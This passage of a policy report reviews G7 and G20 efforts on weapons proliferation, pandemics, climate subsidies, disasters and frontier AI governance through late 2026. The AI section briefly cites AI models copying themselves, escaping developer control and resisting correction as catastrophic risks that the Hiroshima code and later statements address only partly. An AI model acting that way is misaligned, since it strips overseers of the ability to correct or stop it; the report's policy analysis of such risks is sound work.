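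More than 100 projects dealt with biological threats. Members helped countries in Africa and Asia to improve biosecurity and detect dangerous agents, which can also help with natural outbreaks. The Global Partnership's list of recent work includes a South-East Asian plan against biological threats, which Canada supported, and a Canadian programme with the World Organisation for Animal Health on deliberately spread disease. In 2025, members also adopted a strategy on technologies such as gene editing and AI.

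This help matters because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. But the Partnership can train staff and equip laboratories only in countries that want its help. New Paradigms Forum's *Our Global Partnership Against Chemical Weapons Abuses*, an American official's speech to the members, stated that Russia still has a biological weapons programme. The Partnership has no power to enter Russian laboratories.

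Chatham House completed the first independent evaluation of the Global Partnership in February 2026. According to the Partnership's summary, the evaluators concluded that it had played "a decisive role" in reducing the risks it was set up to address. They also found that some members hardly take part, that a few countries provide most of the money and leadership, and that the Partnership's image as a Western body is a weakness. The G8 had suggested recruiting China, India, Brazil and South Africa as early as 2011.

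That verdict is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because the evaluators looked at only 13 projects or groups of projects out of thousands. Programmes run by the Canadian and British governments, both members, paid for the study, but its criticisms are specific enough to suggest that the evaluators did not hide failings to please them.

### Export rules for missiles

In 1982 President Ronald Reagan ordered officials to hinder the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and the United States opened talks with the rest of the G7. The seven governments agreed on the outline of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) by 1985 and announced it in April 1987.

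They set the main threshold at a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a history of how American officials chose those numbers. A specialist at a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that a new nuclear power's lightest bomb would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. Officials based the distance on Korea, the most compact region where they expected such missiles to spread.

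The MTCR describes itself as "an informal political understanding", with no legal obligations. Its members, now 35, apply common guidelines through their own export laws:

- They refuse almost all sales of complete rockets and drones above the threshold, and of major parts such as rocket stages and guidance systems.
- They never export factories for making these items.
- They judge less sensitive items, many of which have civilian uses, case by case.
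- If one member has refused a sale, the others consult it before considering the same sale themselves.

The last rule stops a company in one country from picking up business that another country has turned down. Nobody inspects the members. The regime has no secretariat, so France handles the documents and hosts meetings. The United States can also use its own law to sanction companies and governments that export controlled items to certain countries, typically by cutting them off from US government contracts, aid and arms for two years.

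The regime has had some successes. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* lists among them the end of Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together. Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or eliminated missile or space-launch programmes. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles, partly to improve their chances of joining. The effect of the shared rules is difficult to separate from that of American pressure, and some of the restraint was temporary. South Korea joined in 2001 after the United States accepted South Korean missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres, and in 2012 the two governments raised the limit to 800 kilometres.

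Iran, India, North Korea and Pakistan continued their missile programmes with some foreign help, and all four have deployed missiles that can travel more than 1,000 kilometres. China, which was outside the regime, contributed heavily to Pakistan's programme. China applied to join in 2004, but members turned it down because Chinese firms were still selling sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea. North Korea and Iran have since become suppliers themselves, and their customers include Russia, which has belonged to the regime since 1995.

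The United States has also loosened its own reading of the rules. In September 2025 it decided to treat certain large drones like fighter aircraft, which removes the strong presumption against selling them. An American official said the change would make the country "the premier drone provider", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. Members can change the common list only by consensus, but each applies the guidelines at its own discretion, so the United States did not need the other members' agreement.

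CSIS goes further and favors selling more missiles and drones to allies. It argues that refusing sales no longer keeps these weapons scarce, since Turkey, China and others will supply them. This argument is persuasive for drones, which many countries now make, but less so for long-range ballistic missiles, because far fewer countries can build them and a buyer could use them to deliver nuclear weapons.

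### The members' own nuclear weapons

The G7's efforts on nuclear arms themselves have produced mostly declarations. In April 1996, ten years after the Chernobyl accident, its leaders met President Boris Yeltsin in Moscow for a special summit on nuclear safety and security. Much of the discussion concerned reactors and the smuggling of nuclear material, but the leaders also committed to completing a treaty by September that would ban all nuclear test explosions.

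Negotiators met that deadline, and governments began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. It has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

That year Japan hosted the G7 in Hiroshima and persuaded the other leaders to issue a separate statement on disarmament, the first in the group's history. In this "Hiroshima Vision", the G7 (2023) committed itself to a world without nuclear weapons "with undiminished security for all". This is a large condition, because a government that relies on nuclear weapons can always say that giving them up would make it less secure. The leaders criticised Russia and China, but they set no number or date for cutting the American, British and French arsenals.

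Wada and Kobayashi (2023) reported from Hiroshima that survivors of the atomic bombings were disappointed by the G7's Hiroshima Vision (*A-bomb survivors and others express disappointment and dissatisfaction at Hiroshima Vision*). The statement did not mention the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which no G7 country has joined.

The limits on nuclear arsenals came from talks between Washington and Moscow. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the long-range weapons ready for use. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *The NPT after New York*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, notes that this left the two countries without a binding limit on their strategic arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. They hold about 90% of the world's nuclear warheads. SIPRI counted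 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026 and found that all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens* (2026).

President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement. Trump declined, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that would include China. Two days after the treaty expired, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while talks began, in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*.

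The talks did not follow. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian daily Kommersant that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

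Trump, Putin and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has always refused three-way negotiations on cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

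The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient", which is fair. The same three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022, when they also endorsed the eventual goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. The Arms Control Association wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. As of early December, nobody had agreed to either step.

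### Why other countries' weapons were easier

G7 governments have found it easier to pay to secure other countries' weapons, or to keep missile parts from others, than to limit their own arsenals. Canada and Germany, for example, paid to destroy Russian nerve agent without weakening their own militaries.

Russia is the most obvious counterexample, because it was a full member of the G8 and let the others help dismantle its weapons. But the Partnership helped Russia carry out decisions it had already made, and did not persuade it to give up anything it still wanted. Russia had already agreed by treaty to destroy the chemical weapons, its navy had already retired the submarines, and the plutonium was surplus to its military needs.

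The missile regime did require members to give up sales, but they kept their own missiles, and the rules allowed the United States to go on supplying Trident nuclear missiles to Britain. American policy on new members also favours the five recognised nuclear powers. Other countries are supposed to give up ballistic missiles above the threshold before they join, although the United States made an exception for Ukraine.

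Nuclear powers have sometimes agreed to limit their own arsenals. In the 1991 START treaty and later in New START, the United States and Russia, though rivals, each accepted cuts or limits in return for the same from the other. Most G7 members have no nuclear weapons to trade, but G7 leaders can still push such negotiations along, as they did in 1996 with the deadline for a nuclear test ban.

Biological weapons should be easier for the G7 to act on, because every member has renounced them by treaty and none has a declared arsenal to protect. Members have been willing to fund safer laboratories abroad. Opening their own laboratories to international inspectors would be a bigger commitment, and the United States rejected the draft inspection rules in 2001.

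## What have the forums done about pandemics, climate change and disasters?

The G20's most solid achievement on these dangers is the Pandemic Fund, which by March 2026 had awarded $1.4 billion to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. The experts who proposed such a fund wanted it to raise $10 billion a year. On climate change, members have never agreed on what a promise their leaders made in 2009 meant. The G20's working group on disasters, set up only in 2023, is not on the American agenda for 2026.

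### What the G20's experts asked for

In January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the G20 asked a High Level Independent Panel, made up mainly of economic and financial experts, how the world should pay to prevent another pandemic. The panel's report that June, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), called for at least $75 billion of new international money over five years, or $15 billion a year. Two thirds of this would go through a new Global Health Threats Fund, to which countries would contribute in shares agreed beforehand.

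The total covered networks to spot new diseases, help for national health systems, and factories that could switch quickly to making vaccines, tests and treatments. The panel regarded this as the bare minimum. It left out another $9 billion a year for fighting drug-resistant infections and made cautious assumptions about spare factory capacity. A group of economists, including panel member Michael Kremer, estimated that installing enough vaccine capacity alone would cost $60 billion, about twice what the panel had allowed for all medical supplies.

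Covid-19 had by then cost governments about $10 trillion. The panel calculated that the next major pandemic, even if it were 20 years away, would cost governments at least ten times as much as two decades of extra preparation. This comparison assumes the preparation works, but the spending would pay for itself even if it prevented only one such pandemic in ten.

South Africa reconvened the experts during its G20 presidency, and they reviewed the results in the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025). Governments had followed only part of the advice:

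| Proposal in 2021 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A fund raising $10 billion a year from agreed shares | The Pandemic Fund, with nearly $3 billion in voluntary commitments by March 2026 |
| A Global Health Threats Board of health and finance ministers | Not created; the G20 set up a task force instead |
| An independent scientific panel on epidemic threats | Not created by late 2025 |
| Regular published assessments of each country's preparedness | Not created by late 2025 |
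| Fast, automatic loans from the World Bank and IMF in a pandemic | Not in place by late 2025 |
| Members' fixed fees to cover two thirds of the World Health Organization's basic budget | Members agreed in 2022 to work towards half |

The experts were asked to cover only pandemics, but they wrote that a lesson of Covid-19 was "to plan for catastrophic risks generally", and suggested that other groups could work out how. Three years later the T20 was still asking the G20 for such a study, so evidently nobody had taken up the suggestion.

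### A board that became a task force

The Global Health Threats Board was the most ambitious of the abandoned ideas. The panel modelled it loosely on the Financial Stability Board. Its members would have been G20 health and finance ministers, regional organisations and some of the countries most exposed to outbreaks. They would have directed the new fund, overseen assessments of countries' preparedness, and reported to G20 leaders and the UN. A permanent secretariat and three-year terms for the board's leaders would have given it continuity as the G20 presidency changed each year.

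In Rome that October, G20 ministers created a Joint Finance-Health Task Force instead. According to GCC Business News, they could not agree on the separate financing facility that the United States and Indonesia wanted, and asked the task force to explore the options. The task force had no money of its own. The Nation (Thailand)'s *G-20 announces new global body to respond to future pandemics* (2021) reported that David Miliband, a former British foreign secretary who had served on the panel, feared people would now think "future pandemics have been taken care of".

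The board was most likely dropped because governments feared weakening the World Health Organization (WHO). An article from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021) argued that the new board and fund would undermine the WHO, although this was not an official Chinese position. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told G20 finance leaders in February 2022 that reform would succeed only if his agency's role grew (Reuters, *WHO calls for strengthened role as U.S. proposes new pandemic fund*, 2022). An article in Think Global Health made a similar case against a proposed council of heads of government, arguing that each new health body needs further arrangements to coordinate it with the others.

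Most of these objections concerned the fund or the council, so they are only indirect evidence about the board. The fund went ahead despite them, which suggests that something else also counted against the board. A fund requires something only of its donors, whereas the board would have overseen published assessments of how well each country had prepared. G20 members have resisted much milder monitoring.

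### From pledges to grants

Think Global Health was more optimistic about the task force than its critics were. After the Rome summit, it described the task force as a tactical step towards a fund, and this proved right. Indonesia took over the G20 presidency and pushed for a fund together with the United States. By the following spring, finance ministers meeting in Washington had reached a consensus on a fund at the World Bank, according to VOV World's *G20 agrees to set up global pandemic preparedness fund*.

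The Pandemic Fund began work in September 2022. Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges* reported that it had $1.4 billion in pledges, while poorer countries' preparations were underfunded by an estimated $10.5 billion a year. Two years later the fund sought another $2 billion, and a pledging event in Brazil brought new pledges to just under half of that.

By July 2025 governments and foundations had pledged about $3 billion to the Pandemic Fund but had signed contracts for only a little over $2 billion. About a third came from the United States, which has since cut its spending on global health. The fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) put total commitments at nearly $3 billion in March 2026, so very little new money had arrived in eight months. In its first three and a half years, the fund raised less than a tenth of what the panel recommended.

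The Pandemic Fund has held three rounds of grants, most recently in February 2026, when its board allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects. Applicants have asked for more than six times what it could give. The fund also counts $10.1 billion from recipient governments and international partners towards its projects, which brings its portfolio to $11.5 billion. That total is a poor measure of what the G20 achieved, because partners might have spent some of the money anyway.

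The early results are encouraging. Projects from the Pandemic Fund's first two rounds have trained more than 140,000 people, most of them community health workers, to recognise and investigate outbreaks. Some projects aim to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more day and respond within another seven. They met this demanding target in 52% of the outbreaks they tracked, up from 14% in the previous progress report. The Fund drew these figures from its own projects, and the number of outbreaks is small.

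Quick detection would help against a natural or an engineered virus, but it would not stop someone from engineering one. In 2025 the panel warned that AI, gene editing and DNA synthesis had made it easier to alter pathogens. It proposed that the G20 and other better-off countries spend between 0.5% and 1% of their defence budgets on biosecurity, disease surveillance and faster vaccines. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, so the lower figure could come to more than $13 billion a year. Defence budgets may be a more promising source of money than aid budgets, which many governments are cutting.

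### The G7's 100-day target

The G7 has concentrated on responding to pandemics faster. Under Britain's presidency in 2021 it adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of experts identifying a pandemic threat. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that having a vaccine at 100 days could have saved more than 8 million lives by the end of 2021.

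To meet the target, most of the work has to happen before an outbreak. Scientists develop prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses, so that they only have to adapt one to a new threat. Regulators agree in advance how to run the trials, and factories stay in use making other products. A small international secretariat tracks the progress of governments, companies and research funders.

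Vaccines have received most of the attention. When the G20 High Level Independent Panel reviewed the mission in November 2025, it found that no global body was responsible for developing or paying for tests, treatments and protective equipment. Many viruses that could cause a pandemic had no treatment in the middle or late stages of human trials. Development banks from the G7 countries are working on a way to finance emergency production, but the panel judged the overall effort fragmented.

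The neglect of protective equipment would be especially harmful in the worst pandemics. A vaccine must match the virus, and 100 days is a long time to wait for one if an engineered disease spreads quickly and kills a large share of those infected. Reusable respirators work against almost any airborne disease, including new ones, and they keep for years. The panel suggested at least one factory hub in each region, with stockpiles. The technology is simple compared with vaccine development, and G7 governments could pay for it without waiting for a scientific advance.

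### A binding treaty that does not yet bind anyone

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's members meet, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against it and 11 abstained, including the G20 members Italy and Russia.

Countries cannot sign the pandemic agreement until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens. Then 60 of them must ratify it before it takes effect.

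The dispute over the annex is old. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's network because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

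Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, but WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time. In September they still had not agreed on which pathogens the system would cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, or whom its advisory group would report to (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, after two weeks of talks, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The countries now aim to have the annex ready for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

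The G20 contributed little to this treaty. At Rome in 2021, its leaders welcomed only "consideration" of a pandemic agreement, which Think Global Health read as a sign that they disagreed about having one. In March 2024, two months before the negotiators' original deadline, Brazil held an online meeting of G20 health ministers to discuss the talks. The meeting produced only the G20's *Chair's Summary* (2024), and the negotiators missed the deadline. G20 members include both the countries with the largest drug companies and several of those demanding a fairer share of the vaccines, so a compromise among them would have been valuable. But the ministers, like the negotiators in Geneva, failed to settle the dispute.

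American withdrawal has weakened the treaty. President Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO in January 2025, and the departure took effect a year later. Think Global Health's *The Pandemic Treaty* (2025) notes that American negotiators had already left the pandemic talks by February 2025. The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, and the organisation cut its basic budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The agreement will also place no obligations on the United States, where many of the leading vaccine makers are based. Individual companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, but the government would have no treaty duty to let their products leave the country in an emergency.

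The same rift has reached the G20. In 2025 the United States blocked consensus among G20 health ministers, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Blocking Consensus on G20 Health Ministers’ Statement*, and their meeting ended with a chair's statement. The United States did not include health among the four subjects it chose for its own G20 presidency.

### The promise on fossil fuel subsidies

At Pittsburgh in 2009, G20 leaders promised to "phase out and rationalize over the medium term inefficient fossil fuel subsidies" and to help the poorest people pay for energy. The economic case was strong, because subsidies encourage people to burn more fuel and cost governments a great deal. Much of the benefit also goes to richer households, which own more cars and use more electricity.

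The leaders did not define "inefficient" or say when the medium term would end. At Ise-Shima, Japan, in 2016, G7 leaders committed to eliminating inefficient fossil fuel subsidies and encouraged all countries to do so by 2025. Later G7 summits repeated the deadline. When 2025 ended, Germany was still taxing diesel less heavily than petrol, and the United States was still letting oil companies write off most of their drilling costs immediately. Because there is no agreed definition of an inefficient subsidy, governments can deny that either policy is one.

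Estimates of the total also depend on the definition:

- The International Energy Agency compares what consumers pay with the price of the same fuel on the world market. On this measure, subsidies came to about $310 billion in 2009, $180 billion in 2020, more than $1 trillion in 2022 and $620 billion in 2023.
- The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, counts individual tax breaks and budget payments, including those to producers. This picks up support that does not push the pump price below the world price.
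- The IMF gives one figure for fuel sold below its supply cost, $1.3 trillion in 2022, and another of $7 trillion that adds the damage from air pollution and warming, along with forgone consumption taxes.

The $7 trillion figure is useful for deciding how heavily to tax fuel, but it is a poor test of whether the G20 has kept its promise, because few people would call the absence of a carbon tax a subsidy. The narrow measure leaves out too much. Britain has long said that it has no fossil fuel subsidies because its consumers pay at least the world price, even though it gives tax relief to oil and gas producers.

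The totals also rise and fall with the oil price, because governments that hold down domestic prices pay a larger subsidy when oil becomes more expensive, even if their policies stay the same. Government decisions matter too. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many governments chose to shelter households from high energy bills. India and Indonesia had cut fuel subsidies around 2014, when oil was getting cheaper and the cuts hurt less. That timing suggests that budgets and prices influenced them more than the Pittsburgh promise did.

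The G20 set up voluntary reviews, in which pairs of members examined each other's subsidies. China and the United States went first, in 2016, followed by Germany and Mexico. The reviews made useful information public, but each country chose which of its own policies to submit, and none had to abolish the subsidies it identified as inefficient.

A narrower climate promise turned out better. At Rome in 2021, G20 leaders agreed to stop public financing of new coal power plants abroad by the end of that year, two months away, excluding plants that capture their emissions. Public lenders have mostly stopped financing such plants, although China, the largest of them, had announced its own decision to stop a month before the summit. The promise did not cover the coal plants that members were building at home.

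### The working group on disasters

India created the G20's working group on disaster risk reduction during its 2023 presidency. It gave the group five priorities: early warning systems for everyone, infrastructure that can withstand disasters, national financing arrangements, better recovery, and natural barriers such as wetlands. The following year, Brazil added a sixth priority, on inequality, and ministers adopted a declaration. The group has mainly produced principles, reports and exchanges of experience. It has no fund, and it relies heavily on the UN's disaster office for expertise.

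Its work could reduce the harm from a global catastrophe even if it never mentions one, because a country with good warning systems and emergency finance is better prepared for any crisis. However, it had not addressed the largest dangers when T20 Brasil reviewed it in 2024. Most disaster planning assumes that unaffected regions can send help, an assumption that would not hold if harvests failed on several continents.

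The T20 also pointed out that governments have little data on how one disaster sets off another, such as when a damaged port interrupts food supplies elsewhere. The G20 would be well suited to collecting this data because its members handle most of the world's trade and would not need to agree about human extinction to do the work.

The group has no role in the American programme for 2026, though Britain could bring it back in 2027.

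### Why some efforts produced money

Every G20 member had to agree to the Pandemic Fund, but contributions were voluntary. The World Bank already had the accountants and legal arrangements to hold the money, and two finance ministers, Janet Yellen of the United States and Sri Mulyani Indrawati of Indonesia, had pressed from the start for health and finance ministries to work together. It also helped that Indonesia chaired the G20 when the fund was set up. The Global Partnership on weapons had grown in a similar way, with each donor choosing what to pay for.

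Keeping the promise on subsidies would have required much more of each government. Every member would have had to raise fuel prices for its voters or withdraw tax breaks from its companies, and willing countries could not do this for the others. The pathogen annex has the same problem, because a system for sharing samples and vaccines leaves dangerous gaps if major countries stay out.

Institutions outside the forum have also lasted better than those inside it. The fund has its own board at the World Bank, so it kept awarding grants in 2026 while the country chairing the forum was cutting health aid. But nothing obliges donors to refill it. The panel had asked governments to contribute agreed shares because it expected them to lose interest after Covid-19, and its 2025 review found that they had.

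## What has the G7 agreed on advanced AI?

The G7's main agreement on advanced AI is a voluntary code of conduct for the companies that build it, which the leaders endorsed in October 2023. Since 2025 companies have been able to publish reports on how they follow the code. In 2026 the members took up frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but so far they have agreed only to talk and share information. No G7 text requires a company to test a model, delay its release or withdraw it.

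### The Hiroshima code

ChatGPT had been public for about six months when Japan hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. The leaders responded by starting the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of ministerial talks about AI that can produce text, images and computer code. The ministers met online for an hour on 7 September and agreed that the world urgently needed a code of conduct for AI developers, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023). Most of the shared concerns they gave as examples were familiar, such as disinformation, copyright, privacy and fairness, but they also listed security and safety.

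On 30 October the leaders endorsed 11 guiding principles and a longer code that explains what developers should do to follow each one. In December the G7 adopted a version of the principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use.

Parts of the code have little to do with catastrophe. For example, developers should label content that AI has produced and respect copyright. Five of the actions matter more for the worst outcomes:

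- Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before they release a system and afterwards, with outside testers as well as their own. The risks to consider include help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models.
- After release, they should look for weaknesses, incidents and patterns of misuse, and deal with them.
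- They should share information about incidents and dangers with other developers, governments and researchers.
- They should protect their systems against theft, including theft by their own staff. This covers a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- They should give priority to research that makes AI safer.

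The reference to models copying themselves is the closest the code comes to mentioning loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. If a model could copy itself onto other computers, its developer might be unable to switch it off. The seven governments put this in writing in 2023, when many people still regarded the idea as science fiction.

However, the code sets no thresholds. Under the code, developers should not build or release systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, but each company decides what counts as substantial. If two companies tested their models for biological weapons risks and got the same worrying result, one could release its model while the other held back, and both could say they had followed the code.

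Companies do not sign the code, but any developer in any country can say that it follows the code and file a report. Governments outside the G7 can join a Friends Group, which began in May 2024. It had 69 countries and the European Union on its list by August 2026, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site that also counts 52 companies and organisations in a supporting "partners' community". Joining either group signals approval of the process but does not require a government to regulate anyone.

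### What companies report

The code had no follow-up at first, so it was hard to tell what difference it made. The OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025 to address this.

A company that takes part answers a long questionnaire in its own words. The seven sections cover how it identifies risks, how it manages them and keeps its systems secure, what it publishes about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-made content, what safety research it funds, and how its work benefits society. The OECD then publishes the answers online, where governments, customers, researchers and rival companies can read them.

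Companies face no penalty for giving vague answers or for not taking part. Nobody checks a company's answers against its models or records. Publication creates some pressure, since a journalist or former employee could point out a false claim, and a company that misled its customers might face a consumer protection case in its home country. But a company can avoid that risk by writing in generalities.

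Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 2 October 2026, 31 had answered a revised questionnaire. Seven were Japanese companies both times, as 春夏冬 points out, so all the growth came from elsewhere.

The number of reports is a poor measure of success. A few companies build the models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and it matters far more whether those companies take part and how frankly they report than whether dozens of smaller ones take part. The first round included several of the leading American developers but no Chinese one.

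The OECD published an analysis of 20 reports in September 2025. Companies typically described several layers of testing and safeguards, including "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Few companies other than the largest technology firms had made much progress in marking AI-made content. The analysis is a useful survey of what companies say they do, but the analysts had only the companies' own accounts and could not tell how well the safeguards worked.

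For existential risk, the most useful information companies could publish would be the results of tests for dangerous abilities, in a form that let outsiders compare models. The questionnaire mainly covers methods. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers promised to start discussions on the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks", which suggests that they also found the companies' assessments hard to compare.

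### From prosperity to security

By the time the leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, their interest had shifted to the economy. They made 150 commitments on all subjects, and the one text devoted to AI was titled "AI for Prosperity". Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit, write that the leaders prioritized the use of AI by governments and businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones, and also addressed infrastructure and worker retraining. Another article in the volume called the agreement on AI and quantum technology "a major step forward".

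The follow-up kept the same emphasis. In December 2025 the responsible ministers met in Montréal to advance what the G7 (2025) called "our collective priorities in economic competitiveness and prosperity". Their main AI document, the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), recommended practical steps to help small firms start using AI. These steps may well be good policy, but they have no bearing on whether anyone can control a frontier model.

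One group of officials, the G7 Cyber Expert Group, had continued to work on risk. It brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, and it issued a statement on AI in autumn 2025. According to HM Treasury's (2025) summary, the group encouraged governments to monitor new developments, work with companies and academics, and act on the cybersecurity risks that AI may pose.

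The digital ministers changed their emphasis under the French presidency. At their meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026, they made secure AI their first priority and the adoption of AI by small firms their second. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they acknowledged that criminals or hostile groups could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". That list leaves out nuclear weapons, which the 2023 code included, and loss of control, although the ministers accepted that AI could have "design flaws".

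They also wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks, and their practical commitments were modest. They praised the revised Hiroshima questionnaire and agreed to bring together governments' AI testing bodies, the OECD and others for the talks on comparing risk assessments.

### The company heads at Evian

The leaders met at Evian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June. On the last day they held a working lunch with the heads of AI companies on the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. According to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), those due to attend included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with the heads of smaller companies from the other member countries, including Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and Sakana AI of Japan.

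The executives had different aims. Li (2026) reported in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that the most powerful companies told the democratic governments that frontier AI needs global rules. Cohere's head, Aidan Gomez, wanted partnerships that would let other G7 countries own their models, data and computers instead of depending on a foreign supplier.

A decision in Washington the week before had made dependence the more urgent subject. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models up to then. The Trump administration then ordered the company to block all non-Americans from using them, wherever they were, citing an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer. According to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), it announced the suspension on 13 June,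 two days before the summit began.

Anthropic had developed Mythos to find flaws in computer code so that defenders could repair them, but attackers could use the same ability to break in. The other governments objected that their banks, hospitals and cybersecurity agencies had lost a defensive tool overnight because of a decision they had no part in. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI".

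Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly. But she argued that both sides would benefit if Europeans could "safely use the best AI models", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*.

As a compromise, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to the restricted American models. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the partners would use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China.

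The scheme would let more defenders use a model that finds security flaws, so they could repair more software before attackers strike. But each new partner is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. The United States would presumably choose the partners, so the other countries would still depend on its goodwill.

It would also address only part of the danger. Controlling who can use a model helps against terrorists and criminals, but not against a model that escapes its developer's control. That could happen inside an American laboratory before anyone abroad had access.

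### What the leaders signed

President Emmanuel Macron said at the close of the 2026 G7 summit that the seven leaders had unanimously adopted nine statements. *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026) lists statements on cancer, Ebola, critical minerals, drug trafficking and children's safety online, among others, but none devoted to AI.

The leaders' joint position on the risks and opportunities of AI is a single paragraph in their statement on economic growth. Citing "the rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models", the G7 leaders made three requests:

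- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" with financial supervisors and technology companies, and consider the effects on productivity and jobs.
- The Cyber Expert Group should "as appropriate" share more information and identify good practice.
- Cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups should talk to each other more.

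The leaders were more worried about what the newest models could do than they had been a year earlier in "AI for Prosperity", but they had mostly financial risks in mind. They did not mention biological weapons, which their digital ministers had named less than three weeks before, or loss of control. Choosing finance officials makes sense if the fear is an attack on the banks, but central bankers have no particular expertise in engineered viruses or in models that resist correction.

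News reports of a pledge of closer coordination were accurate but made the text sound stronger than it is, since the leaders mostly asked other people to hold discussions. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, which attended as guests, also supported the statement. India and Brazil attended too but are not among its supporters, although any reservations they had may have been about its long passages on trade and economic imbalances.

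Macron described a more ambitious outcome. He told reporters that the leaders would build "a platform for discussion and cooperation" over the coming months, where democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security threats. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he said, adding that ministers would finish the work in September.

The leaders' paragraph on AI includes neither a platform nor common standards, so the evidence for this agreement is the account of the host, Macron. He had no obvious reason to invent it, and the other leaders may well have agreed informally over lunch. But a government that later wanted to stay out could point out that it had never endorsed the agreement in writing. iTnews likewise reported only that the leaders had discussed the "trusted partners" scheme.

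### The ministers' meeting in October

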